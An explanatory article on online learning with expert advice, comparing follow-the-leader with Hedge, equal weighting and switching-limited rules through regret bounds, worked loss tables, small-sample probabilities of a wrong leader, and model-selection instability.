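# Following the best model so far or weighting them all: small samples, stability and switching costs

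## Choosing among models as their results come in

Prediction with expert advice is the problem of repeatedly deciding how much to rely on each of several predictive models while evidence about their accuracy is still arriving. A weather office with three forecasting models faces this problem every morning, and a central bank with a dozen models of economic growth faces it every quarter. Both must act on a forecast without knowing which model will do best, using only the models' records so far. One policy is to rely entirely on the model with the best record. Other policies spread reliance over all the models, allow for the best model to change, or discourage switching between models.

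The idea comes from game theory. According to Orabona's (2019) textbook *Online Learning*, in 1957 the statistician James Hannan designed a randomised strategy for repeated games whose average shortfall against the best fixed action shrinks to zero. Computer scientists reached the same problem around 1990, when Volodya Vovk published one weighting algorithm and Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) analysed another in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Freund and Schapire (1997) then extended the method to any bounded loss in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, and named it Hedge.

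### Losses, leaders and regret

A learner chooses among K models, which the learning literature calls experts. A model may be a formula, a person or another learning algorithm, and the learner doesn't need to know how it works. In each round, every model issues a prediction. The learner then assigns each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and acts. When the outcome arrives, each model receives a loss, a number that scores how bad its prediction was. Losses usually lie between 0 and 1, and any bounded loss can be rescaled to that range. The round's results are added to the record before the next round begins. The data arrive in a single stream that passes once, so there is no separate training phase and the learner cannot rerun the data to tune a setting.

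*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) illustrates the setting with rain forecasts. Each morning, every model outputs a probability p of rain. The outcome y is 1 if it rains that day and 0 if it stays dry, and the model's loss is |p − y|. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains, its loss is 0.2. This is also the chance of being wrong that day for someone who predicts rain at random with probability 0.8.

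An invented run of six days with three models looks like this:

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of C | Total of A | Total of B | Total of C | Leader after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | B |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | B |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | B |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | B |
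| 6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | B |

The totals are cumulative losses, so model A's total after two rounds is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The leader is the model with the lowest cumulative loss so far, which is A after the first round and B from then on.

A learner who always relies on the current leader starts with equal weights, because all three models are tied at zero. In the first round the learner loses the average of the three models' losses, 0.4. In the second round the learner relies on A, then the leader, and loses 0.6. From the third round on the learner relies on B and loses 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which brings the total over all six rounds to 2.1. B, the best single model in hindsight, has lost 1.8. The difference, 0.3, is the learner's regret.

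Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that in the worst case no method predicts better than random guessing, so a worst-case analysis of the loss alone is uninformative. Regret instead measures the difference in loss, which allows for the difficulty of the data. If all the models do badly, the learner may do badly too, and regret measures only how much worse it does. A learner is usually said to succeed when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so that regret per round goes to zero.

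The benchmark is a single model used in every round, but a stricter one is possible. In the table, a learner who relied on A in the first round and on B afterwards would have lost only 1.4, less than any single model. Tracking regret is the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best sequence of models with at most m changes. With one change allowed, the leader-following learner's tracking regret is 2.1 − 1.4 = 0.7.

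### Averaging predictions and drawing a model at random

A learner can use weights in two ways. It can take a weighted average of the models' predictions and act on the result, or it can draw one model at random, with the weights as probabilities, and act on that model's prediction alone. Littlestone and Warmuth analysed both versions. Suppose the learner gives each model a weight of one third in round 1. It rained that day, and the three forecasts were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. A learner that averages announces 0.6. A learner that draws at random announces one of the three forecasts and has a loss of 0.2, 0.6 or 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.4. A random draw is a kind of selector, meaning any rule that ends by using exactly one of the candidate models.

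Some predictions, such as probabilities and temperatures, can be averaged, but others, such as a choice among three roads or a guess at the next letter of a text, cannot. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) treats the second case separately: when the set of possible actions is not convex (a blend of two allowed actions may not itself be allowed), the learner cannot combine the experts' advice and has to choose at random. Random choice is always possible in principle, though people would object to it in some settings.

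The weighted average of the models' losses connects the two practices. If model k has weight wₖ and loss ℓₖ, this average is Σₖ wₖℓₖ. It equals the expected loss of a learner who draws one model at random, with the weights as probabilities. It is also the loss of someone who divides a stake among the models by weight. Freund and Schapire introduce it this way, with a gambler who splits each race's wager among friends according to how well they have been doing. If the loss is convex, a learner who averages the models' predictions using these weights loses at most this much.

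A loss is convex in the prediction if, for any two predictions p and q and any a between 0 and 1,

loss(a·p + (1 − a)·q) ≤ a·loss(p) + (1 − a)·loss(q).

The straight line between two points on the loss curve never runs below the curve. Adding one model at a time extends this inequality from two predictions to K. The loss of the averaged prediction is therefore at most the weighted average of the models' losses, which is Jensen's inequality. Any upper bound on that weighted average also applies to the loss of the averaged prediction. Freund and Schapire use this step to extend their guarantee from choosing a model at random to averaging the predictions, when the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, the square of that distance, or the logarithmic loss used in investment problems.

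How much averaging the forecasts improves on drawing one model at random depends on the loss function. With the loss |p − y| and a yes-or-no outcome, it gains nothing, because all the forecasts err on the same side. In round 1, the averaged forecast of 0.6 loses 0.4, the same as the expected loss of a random draw. With squared loss, averaging helps. The three models lose 0.04, 0.36 and 0.16 in round 1, an average of about 0.187, while the averaged forecast loses 0.16. The difference, about 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts around their mean. Under squared loss the gain always equals this variance, so averaging helps more when the models disagree more.

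Even when Jensen's inequality holds, the best model can do better than the average. Model A's squared loss that day was 0.04, a quarter of the averager's loss. If the loss is not convex, the inequality can fail. For example, if one model steers a boat to the left of a rock and another steers it to the right, both courses are safe, but averaging them can send the boat into the rock.

### Losses from a fixed source and losses from an opponent

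How well a learner can do depends on how the losses arise. In the stochastic setting, each round's set of losses is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The models' losses within a round may be related (all three forecasts may fail on the same freak storm), but yesterday's losses help predict today's only through what they show about the distribution. Each model therefore has a fixed expected loss, and its past losses are a fair sample of its future ones. Economic series seldom satisfy the independence assumption, since bad quarters come in runs. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) relaxes it by keeping the distribution fixed but letting losses depend on earlier ones, as long as the dependence fades with time.

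The adversarial setting drops the assumption that losses are drawn from a probability distribution. The losses may be any sequence, including one that an opponent chooses to make the learner perform badly. Few real environments are hostile in this sense, but a guarantee that holds for every sequence also holds for the one that actually occurs, so nobody has to argue that the world is regular.

Orabona gives a short argument for how hard this setting is. Suppose there are two models and the learner picks one each round by a deterministic rule. An opponent who knows the rule can work out the next pick and give that model a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The two models' losses also add up to T, so the better model has lost at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2. The regret therefore grows linearly with the number of rounds, whichever deterministic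 rule the learner uses.

The argument fails if the learner chooses a model at random. The opponent may know the learner's weights, and in Freund and Schapire's analysis may even choose the losses in response to them, but has to fix the losses before the draw. With equal weights on the two models, the learner's expected loss is T/2 instead of T. Averaging, where it is possible, has the same effect without a random draw. Littlestone and Warmuth found a milder form of the difference for yes-or-no predictions. Their randomised version can bring its expected long-run mistake rate arbitrarily close to that of the best model in the pool, while the limiting bound for their deterministic version, which takes a weighted vote, is twice as high.

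These objections to deterministic rules don't apply when the source is fixed and doesn't react to the learner. According to *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* (2018), deterministic policies are enough to bring regret per round to zero in stationary random environments, but they fail against an informed adversary.

### What the learner gets to see

With full feedback, the learner sees every model's loss in each round, even for models that played no part in the decision. Forecasts usually work this way, because anyone can score all three models once it has rained. With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the model it used. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. Under bandit feedback, a learner that relied on A in the second round of the table would have seen A's loss of 0.6 but not B's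 loss of 0.1. Such a learner has to use a model now and then to keep its record up to date, at the risk of a bad round.

Some cases fall in between. In a foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions the spam filter, whose user corrects it only on messages that reach the inbox. Feedback may also be complete but late. Ballarin and colleagues note that a forecaster who predicts several steps ahead must weight the models on an outdated record. For example, someone who issues a year-ahead forecast every quarter must choose the weights before the last three forecasts can be scored.

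### What counts as a small sample

In the stochastic setting, forty rounds may be plenty or far too few, depending on the gap Δ, the difference in expected loss between the best model and the runner-up. The random error in a model's average loss over T rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√T, so it takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds to distinguish a difference of Δ from noise. Adding candidates increases the number of rounds needed, since each inferior model could have a lucky streak, but the increase is only logarithmic in K, the number of models. A sample is therefore small when T is not much larger than (ln K)/Δ².

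For ten models and a gap of 0.1, this yardstick is about 230 rounds. Going from ten models to a hundred doubles it, and halving the gap quadruples it to about 920. Ballarin and colleagues likewise find that their guarantees depend only logarithmically on the number of models, while the gap plays a key role. Their application is quarterly US economic growth, where 230 rounds would be nearly sixty years of data.

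The learner does not know Δ. In the table, B finished 0.5 ahead of A over six rounds, or about 0.08 per round. Even if that were the true gap, the yardstick for three models would be about 160 rounds. After six, the model with the lowest cumulative loss may well differ from the model with the lowest expected loss. Adversarial losses have no expected loss and therefore no gap, which leaves only the number of rounds and the number of models to measure the sample by.

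### Five policies

The main policies differ in how they turn the record into weights:

- Follow-the-leader puts all the weight on the current leader, and de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, have it split the weight evenly when several models tie.
- Hedge gives every model a weight in proportion to exp(−η × its cumulative loss), where the learning rate η sets how sharply the weights react to differences in the record.
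- Equal weighting gives each model 1/K in every round, whatever the record.
- Fixed share is Hedge with a small fraction of the weight redistributed among the models every round, for situations in which the best model may change.
- A low-switching rule limits how often the learner moves from one model to another, because each move incurs a switching cost.

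## The case for following the current leader

Follow-the-leader gives a weight of 1 to the model with the lowest cumulative loss. If n models tie for the lowest loss, each receives 1/n, so all K models have equal weights in the first round. Some versions break ties by picking one of the leaders at random, which gives the same expected loss.

In Orabona's explanation of the rule, the learner would ideally use whichever choice turns out best over all rounds, but that requires knowledge of the future. The learner instead uses the choice that would have been best up to now.

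The leader is also the model that the record supports most strongly. Suppose K models are alike except that an unknown one is slightly better. *Stochastic One-Sided Full-Information Bandit* (2019) proves that no rule has a higher chance of picking the better model than choosing the leader, averaged over the K possibilities. With a short record, though, even the leader is usually the wrong model.

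Following the current leader has the practical advantage of needing no tuning. Hedge needs a learning rate, fixed share also needs a redistribution fraction, and a rule based on recent errors needs a window length, all of which are hard to choose well in a single pass through the data. Equal weighting needs no tuning either, but it doesn't use the models' past performance. The units of the losses also don't matter when following the leader, since multiplying every loss by the same positive number leaves the leader unchanged.

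The learner also relies on a single model, except during ties. A central bank that follows the leader can publish the equations behind this quarter's forecast and trace an error to its cause, which is harder with a blend of twelve models. Following the leader also works when predictions cannot be averaged.

Finally, follow-the-leader puts no weight on models with poor records, which helps a lot when one candidate is much better than the others. Ballarin and colleagues simulated forecasting problems in which most candidate models used only some of the 30 relevant predictors. When the pool also included the correct model, with all 30, the mean squared error of follow-the-leader was about 1% above that of the best single model in hindsight. The error of equal weighting was 24% to 51% above that of the best model, depending on the design. Without the correct model, this advantage disappeared.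 Follow-the-leader's error was then about 3% above that of the best single model, while equal weighting roughly matched the best model.

### Regret and the number of leader changes

De Rooij and colleagues proved that the regret of follow-the-leader is at most the number of leader changes times the range of the losses. The range is the largest difference between two models' losses in any one round. A leader change is a round in which at least one current leader stops being a leader, and the first round also counts as one.

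The proof takes a few lines. Let hₜ be the learner's loss in round t, and let L*ₜ be the lowest cumulative loss of any model after round t. The increases in this lowest total, L*ₜ − L*ₜ₋₁, add up to the final loss of the best single model. The regret is therefore

Σₜ [hₜ − (L*ₜ − L*ₜ₋₁)].

- If every leader keeps its place in round t, all the leaders had the same loss in that round. The learner had that loss too, and the lowest total rose by the same amount, so the bracket is zero.
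- If a leader loses its place, the learner's loss is still no higher than the highest loss in the round. Every model's total rises by at least the lowest loss in the round, so the lowest total does as well. The bracket is therefore at most the difference between the highest and lowest losses, which is at most the range.

Added up over all rounds, the regret is at most the number of leader changes times the range. In the six-day forecasting example, the leader changed twice, when A emerged from the opening tie and when B overtook A. The range was 0.5, so the regret could be at most 1.0. It was actually 0.3, with 0.2 from the first round and 0.1 from the second. The four rounds after B took the lead added nothing.

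The number of rounds does not appear in this bound. With losses between 0 and 1, a learner who sees three leader changes in a million rounds has regret of at most 3.

### Guarantees when the losses come from a fixed source

If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one model has a lower expected loss than all the others, then with probability one the leader changes only finitely many times. De Rooij and colleagues conclude this from the law of large numbers. If the best model's expected loss per round is lower than the runner-up's by Δ, its expected advantage after t rounds is tΔ, while the random fluctuations in the difference grow only in proportion to √t. With Δ = 0.05, the expected advantage is half of √t after 100 rounds (5 against 10) and five times √t after 10,000 rounds (500 against 100).

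Ballarin and colleagues turned this argument into a numerical bound. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, that each model's own losses are independent over time, that a single model is best by a gap Δ, and that no ties occur after the first round. The expected regret of follow-the-leader is then at most

2 + (2 ln K + 4)/Δ²,

however many rounds follow.

The proof divides the rounds into a warm-up period and the rest. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. By this inequality, the best model is behind after t rounds with probability at most K·exp(−tΔ²/2). This bound falls to 1 after (2 ln K)/Δ² rounds, when the warm-up ends, and shrinks exponentially after that. The proof allows for a leader change in every warm-up round. The expected number of later changes is at most about 4/Δ², and the remaining 2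 in the overall bound covers rounding.

For ten models and a gap of 0.05, the bound is about 3,440, of which the warm-up period accounts for about 1,840. When losses lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed the number of rounds. It is therefore at most 50 after fifty rounds, and the bound gives no information about the first three thousand. Ballarin and colleagues' second version of the bound uses the largest variance of any model's losses, so it is lower when the losses vary little. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives about 295 for the same example.

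Ballarin and colleagues also prove a bound for losses that depend on earlier ones. They measure this dependence by coefficients φₙ, which describe how much the losses up to one round can alter the probabilities of events n or more rounds later. If the distribution stays fixed and the coefficients have a finite sum, the expected regret is at most

3 + 8θ(ln K + 4)/Δ²,

where θ is 1 plus four times the largest such sum for any model. The bound still does not grow with the number of rounds, but for ten models and a gap of 0.05 it is over 20,000 even when θ is 1.

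The same researchers observed far less regret in simulations than these bounds allow. They generated losses for 100 models over 1,000 rounds, with correlations between successive losses from 0 to 0.45 and gaps from 0.01 to 0.3. They repeated each design 500 times. Average regret rose as the gap shrank, but much less than the bounds did, and it hardly changed with the correlation. They call their bounds "extremely conservative". The simulations support following the leader when dependence is moderate, though the best model stayed the same throughout every design.

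#### Sharper bounds

The 1/Δ² bound is loose partly because it counts up to a full unit of loss for every leader change, while relying on a slightly inferior model usually adds much less. If each round's whole set of losses is independent of all earlier rounds, following a model whose expected loss is 0.05 above the best model's adds an average of 0.05 per round to the learner's loss. A learner who needs on the order of (ln K)/Δ² rounds to find the best model, with an extra loss of about Δ per round, has a regret of order (ln K)/Δ.

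Ballarin and colleagues prove an explicit bound of this order, which also allows ties:

[4(1 + ln(K − 1)) + ln K]/Δ.

For ten models and a gap of 0.05, the figure is about 302, which is less than a tenth of the earlier one but still too large to be useful after fifty rounds. The stronger assumption matters because each model's losses can be independent over time even when one model's loss today depends on another's loss yesterday. Knowing which model leads could then help predict its next loss, and following the wrong leader might add more loss than that model's average disadvantage.

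No other rule can improve on this order. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019) proves that for every algorithm there is a distribution with a gap of at least Δ on which the learner's expected excess loss over the best model is at least (ln K)/(256Δ). This holds for at least four models, a gap below 1/4 and at least (ln K)/(16Δ²) rounds. In the running example, the lower bound is about 0.18 and the upper bound is 302. Both bounds depend on the gap and the number of models in the same way, but they leave the size of the regret very uncertain.

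All these bounds become useless as the gap approaches zero, but a tiny gap also means that a wrong choice adds little loss. Over T rounds, using a model that is worse by Δ per round adds at most about ΔT to the expected loss. The learner's expected excess loss is thus roughly the smaller of ΔT and (ln K)/Δ, which is largest when Δ is √((ln K)/T) and both equal √(T ln K). Ballarin and colleagues cite results by Kotłowski and others that give follow-the-leader an expected regret of this order without any gap, as long as each round's set of losses is an independent draw. For ten models and fifty rounds, √(T ln K) is about 11. This omits a constant factor, but unlike the gap-based bounds, it can be informative at this sample size.

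In *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting*, Kotłowski proved that follow-the-leader is a minimax strategy at any sample size when losses are either 0 or 1 and each model's losses are independent draws from its own distribution. This means that no rule has a lower worst-case expected regret across all such distributions. Another rule may still do better on a particular set of distributions, and the theorem does not show that the regret is small.

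*An Application of Online Learning to Spacecraft Memory Dump Optimization* (2022) uses this theorem to justify follow-the-leader. The learner repeatedly chooses a pair of offsets for sending a spacecraft's stored data to Earth, and each pair has a fixed but unknown probability of success. If at least one pair always succeeds, regret stays bounded no matter how many rounds are played, because a pair that fails once can never lead again. With K pairs, the learner therefore fails at most K − 1 times.

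### Two models that exchange the lead

The main objection to follow-the-leader is that it can do very badly when the losses do not come from a fixed source. Even *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017), which adopts the rule for a class of control problems, acknowledges that it can "fail catastrophically" in simple problems. De Rooij and colleagues give an example in which model A has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while model B has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

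| Round | Model relied on | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner's loss | Total of A | Total of B | Leader after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B equally | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | B |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | A |
| 5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| 6 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | A |

In every round after the first, the leader starts half a unit ahead and loses a whole unit, which puts the other model half a unit ahead. The learner switches to the new leader just before that model loses a unit. After six rounds the learner has lost 5.25 and A has lost 2.5, so the regret is 2.75.

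The pattern continues indefinitely. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first, while each model loses 1 only in every second round. After T rounds the regret is T/2 − 1/4, or nearly 500 after a thousand rounds. A learner who always weighted the two models equally would have a regret of only 1/4. Hedge also does much better here if its learning rate is low enough.

A small change to the data removes the problem. De Rooij and colleagues also consider losses of 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … for A and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, … for B. The losses still alternate, but B has no loss in the first two rounds, so it stays at least one unit ahead. Follow-the-leader stays with B from the second round on, and its regret remains at ½.

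The harm comes from moving all the weight at once when two totals are close. In a contrasting example from Orabona, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1 each round and loses the squared distance to the true number. The best guess in hindsight is the average of the numbers so far, which moves less and less as the rounds go on. The regret from following the leader therefore grows at most logarithmically, even if an opponent chooses the numbers. A learner who must choose among separate models cannot make such small adjustments.

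Defenders of the rule reply that the alternating sequence rarely occurs in practice. De Rooij and colleagues themselves write that data are often easy in practice, and Mourtada and Gaïffas call worst-case bounds too pessimistic in some situations. If a fair coin decided which of the two models failed in each round, the probability that the leader failed in every round from 2 to 50, as it does in the alternating sequence, would be about one in 560 trillion.

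This reply covers the exact sequence but not milder versions of it. Suppose one of two models fails in each round, and the current leader fails 60% of the time. The learner loses about 0.6 per round, while the better model loses at most 0.5, so regret grows by at least 0.1 per round while the pattern lasts. This pattern could arise without a deliberate opponent. An investment strategy with the best record may attract so much money that its later returns fall. Spammers may learn to get past whichever filter has been catching the most spam. In both cases a model does worse because it leads, and the guarantees for a fixed source no longer apply.

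The reply also depends on a judgement about the world, which the learner may be unable to check. Fifty rounds may be too few to tell a leader that fails 60% of the time from one that fails half the time. If the judgement is wrong, follow-the-leader has no worst-case guarantee to limit the damage.

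## How often the leader is wrong when data are few

Follow-the-leader can pick the wrong model without any opponent. When the record is short, luck alone often puts an inferior model ahead.

Suppose model A is wrong 30% of the time and model B 35% of the time, and each wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Errors are independent between models and across rounds. A's lead is B's cumulative loss minus A's. In each round it rises by 1 if only B is wrong (probability 0.245), falls by 1 if only A is wrong (probability 0.195), and otherwise stays the same. Because these steps are random and independent, the lead is a random walk. Its average step, 0.05, is called its drift.

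After n rounds, A's expected lead is 0.05n. The variance of one step is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.4375, so the standard deviation of the lead is √(0.4375n), or about 0.66√n. By the normal approximation, B is ahead with probability

Φ(−0.05n/√(0.4375n)) ≈ Φ(−0.076√n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This gives 0.37 after 20 rounds, 0.22 after 100 and 0.01 after 1,000. The approximation splits ties evenly between the models, which matters early on: after 20 rounds the chance of a tie is about one in eight.

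The expected lead doesn't reach one standard deviation until round 175, which is more than three years of data for someone who makes one forecast a week. Even then, B leads with probability 0.16.

### Correlated errors and more candidates

The lead changes only in rounds where exactly one model is wrong. If A and B tend to fail in the same rounds, fewer rounds change the lead, but the difference of 0.05 in expected loss stays the same. The lead then has the same drift with less noise, so the better model is easier to identify. The table gives the probability that some model other than A leads, again by the normal approximation.

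| Candidates | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, independent errors | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| A and B, correlation of 0.5 between their errors | 0.32 | 0.14 | below 0.001 |
| A and B, never wrong in the same round | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| A and nine models with B's error rate, all independent | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

In the extreme case, B is wrong in every round where A is wrong and in another 5% of rounds, so B can never lead. Variants of one model are therefore easier to rank than you would expect from their error rates alone, while models built on different ideas are harder to rank.

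More candidates also make a wrong leader more likely. After 100 rounds, each of the nine inferior models has a 0.22 probability of being ahead of A, but the probability that at least one of them is ahead is 0.65. This increase depends on the inferior models failing at different times. If all nine made identical errors, the probability would be only 0.22.

### How often the lead changes hands

Now suppose that two models are equally good, and in each round a fair coin decides which one loses 1 and which loses 0. The lead is then a random walk without drift. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) gives the expected number of ties in n rounds as about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n. After a tie, the next round is equally likely to restore the old leader or to put the other model ahead, so the leader changes about 0.4√n times.

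| Rounds | 0.4√n | Exact expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 12.1 |

The regret bound for follow-the-leader counts every broken tie as a leader change, so its count is about twice as high.

Clauset and colleagues compared the random-walk account with records of 40,747 games of American basketball, football and hockey. A professional basketball game has about 94 scoring events, for which the formula predicts about 8 ties. The actual average was 9.4. Part of the difference is because the scoring team gives up the ball, so the other team is more likely to score next. Correcting for this raises the prediction to about 10.

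If one model is more accurate, the expected number of lead changes stops growing as the run gets longer. In the example with error rates of 30% and 35%, the lead changes between A and B about four times on average, however long the run.

A steady lead is weaker evidence of superiority than it appears. According to *The arcsine law*, the most likely number of lead changes in fair coin tossing is zero. In 100 rounds, the lead never changes about 16% of the time. LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws* states that 50% of such contests have no tie in their second half. So a model that has led without interruption for the last 50 of 100 rounds may be no better than its rival.

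### Why the leader's record looks too good

The leader's cumulative loss is the lowest of several noisy totals, so on average it is below the expected loss of every model. Suppose two models are equally good and exactly one of them errs in each round. After 100 rounds, each has an expected total of 50 errors, but the two totals differ by about 8 on average, so the leader has about 46. Its past error rate is therefore about 46%, but its expected error rate in future rounds is 50%. The leader's past error rate averages 42% after 25 rounds and 48.7% after 1,000.

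Each model's observed error rate is an unbiased estimate of its true error rate, but choosing the model with the lowest observed rate biases the leader's rate downward. This bias grows with the number of candidates. If ten independent models all have a true error rate of 30%, the leader's observed rate after 100 rounds averages about 23%.

A real difference between the models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example with error rates of 30% and 35%, the leader's observed error rate after 100 rounds averages 29.1%, which is below even A's true rate. The leader's expected error rate in the next round is 31.1%, because B is sometimes the leader. A learner can avoid the bias by scoring each leader only on the rounds after choosing it.

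### Breiman's unstable procedures

A single data point can decide which model leads. In the six-day forecasting example, B and A would have tied at 1.7 without the second day.

The problem is worse when the analyst uses the same data to fit the models and to choose among them. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can greatly change the models it produces. Subset selection, which builds a regression from only some of the available variables, is unstable because changing one case can replace several of the chosen variables. Ridge regression keeps all the variables but shrinks their coefficients, and a small change in the data changes the fitted model only slightly.

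To measure the harm from instability, Breiman imagined someone with a "crystal ball" who sees each candidate's true prediction error and picks the candidate with the lowest. The analyst has to choose using estimates. Breiman called the difference in true error between their two choices the predictive loss.

For each experiment in the main simulations, Breiman generated 500 artificial data sets of 60 cases and 30 variables, about 20 of which affected the outcome. In one experiment the analyst chose models by cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts left out. With ten cases left out at a time, subset selection had an average predictive loss of 10.5, while ridge regression and two intermediate methods averaged between 3.1 and 4.3. These losses are squared errors summed over the 60 cases, so 10.5 is about 0.18 per case,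 compared with an unavoidable error of 1 per case from noise.

Subset selection did badly because the analyst couldn't reliably find the good candidates among those it produced. In a further comparison, with between 3 and 27 relevant variables, its crystal-ball choices were about as accurate as those of the other methods, and usually better than those of ridge regression. Breiman also analysed a simplified case with M uncorrelated variables, in which the analyst scores the candidates on a new data set as large as the original. As M grows, the expected predictive loss of ridge regression stays bounded, while that of subset selection grows like the cube root of M.

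The chosen model's estimated error was also too low, by an average of 6.5 when cross-validation left out ten cases at a time and by 19.2 when it left out one. Leaving out one case gives less biased estimates for a model of fixed size, but they are noisier, so the lowest estimate tends to be one that noise has pushed down.

Breiman's remedy was to perturb the data many times, repeat the selection each time, and average the resulting predictors. Three versions reduced subset selection's predictive loss of 10.5 by different amounts:

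- Leaving out ten cases at a time and averaging over 30 such samples brought it down to 7.1.
- Averaging over 60 such samples brought it down to 6.7.
- Adding random noise to the outcomes and averaging over 50 repetitions brought it down to 4.9.

With this stabilisation, the analyst is in effect averaging models rather than selecting one, and loses the simplicity of a single small model. If each selected model has six variables, their average usually has many more.

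### Measuring instability in a particular data set

In practice there is no crystal ball, but the analyst can still perturb the data and see how much the result moves. Yuan and Yang (2003), in *Combining linear regression models*, proposed a measure of this kind, called perturbation instability in estimation (PIE). Cui, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *A Review and Classification of Model Uncertainty*, describe the calculation:

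1. Select a model from the original data. Record its fitted values and σ̂, the estimated standard deviation of the noise.
2. Choose a perturbation size ρ between 0 and 1, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation ρσ̂ to every outcome.
3. Select and fit a model again on the perturbed data. Take the root-mean-square difference between the new and original fitted values, and divide it by σ̂.
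4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and average the results to obtain I(ρ).

PIE is the slope of I(ρ) at ρ = 0. A steep slope means a little extra noise changes the fitted values a lot. Liu and Yang (2010), in *Combining models in longitudinal data analysis*, adapted the measure to repeated measurements on the same people. They calculate the average change at perturbation sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and use the slope of a straight line through the results, since the plot is usually close to linear.

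Yuan and Yang's experiments suggested a rule of thumb that averaging tends to predict better than selecting when PIE is above 0.5. But the extra noise changes the fitted values even if the analyst never switches models, so PIE is already about 0.3 for a fixed linear regression with five coefficients and 50 cases. Liu and Yang therefore divide the instability with selection by the instability when the originally chosen model is kept, and subtract 1. They recommend considering an average if the result is above 1, which means that selection adds more instability than estimating the coefficients does.

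Liu and Yang also propose a simpler check. The analyst generates new data sets from the chosen model, applies the selection method to each, and counts how often it picks a different model. If this happens more than half the time, they conclude that the method cannot identify the best model. This test is fairly easy for a selection method to pass, since the simulated data come from the chosen model.

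### Comparing two stable algorithms

Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that comparing two algorithms by cross-validation can be unstable even when each algorithm is stable. Their main example compares two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties on large coefficients. The Lasso is a form of regression that shrinks coefficients and sets some to exactly zero.

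The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation rely on the ratio

r = nγ/σ²

going to zero as the number of training cases, n, grows. For a single algorithm, γ measures how much its loss on a new case changes when one training case is replaced, after subtracting the average loss over new cases. The variance σ² measures how much the loss, averaged over possible training sets, differs from one new case to another. For a comparison, both quantities refer to the difference between the two algorithms' losses.

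For a single Lasso, σ² stays roughly constant and r goes to zero. As two similar versions of the Lasso learn from more data, their predictions converge, and the σ² of their loss difference shrinks like 1/n². The corresponding γ also shrinks, but not fast enough to keep r from growing at least like √n. A hundredfold increase in training data makes r at least about ten times as large. The theorem assumes a well-behaved linear model with normally distributed noise and at least one variable that has no effect.

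Bayle and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with ten variables, six of which had no effect, and between 100 and 100,000 cases. The intervals worked for a single algorithm but were too narrow for the difference between two. More data did not correct this, so an analyst could easily conclude that one algorithm was better when the evidence did not justify it.

The problem doesn't affect every comparison; in the same researchers' simulations, those between two versions of ridge regression were stable. For the Lasso, they also offer a safer interval, built from separate 97.5% intervals for each algorithm's error. It runs from the lower end of one minus the upper end of the other to the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. If the two intervals are 28–32% and 33–37%, the difference is between 1 and 9 percentage points. With enough data, this covers the true difference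 at least 95% of the time, provided the separate intervals are valid. It can be much wider than the usual interval because it ignores the correlation between the algorithms' errors, and that correlation makes similar models easier to rank.

### When a wrong choice matters

Defenders of follow-the-leader can reply that the leader is most often wrong when the models are nearly tied, and a wrong choice then adds little loss. In the example with error rates of 30% and 35%, a learner who follows the leader for 100 rounds makes about 1.5 more errors on average than A, which makes about 30. Even over an unlimited run, the expected excess is only about 4.4 errors. This is a good reply for someone who cares only about total prediction loss and whose data come from a fixed source.

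The case for following the leader is weaker when switching models carries a large penalty. Two equally good models with opposite losses exchange the lead about 3.5 times in 100 rounds. If the penalty for each switch equals two errors, following the leader adds the equivalent of about seven errors without improving the predictions.

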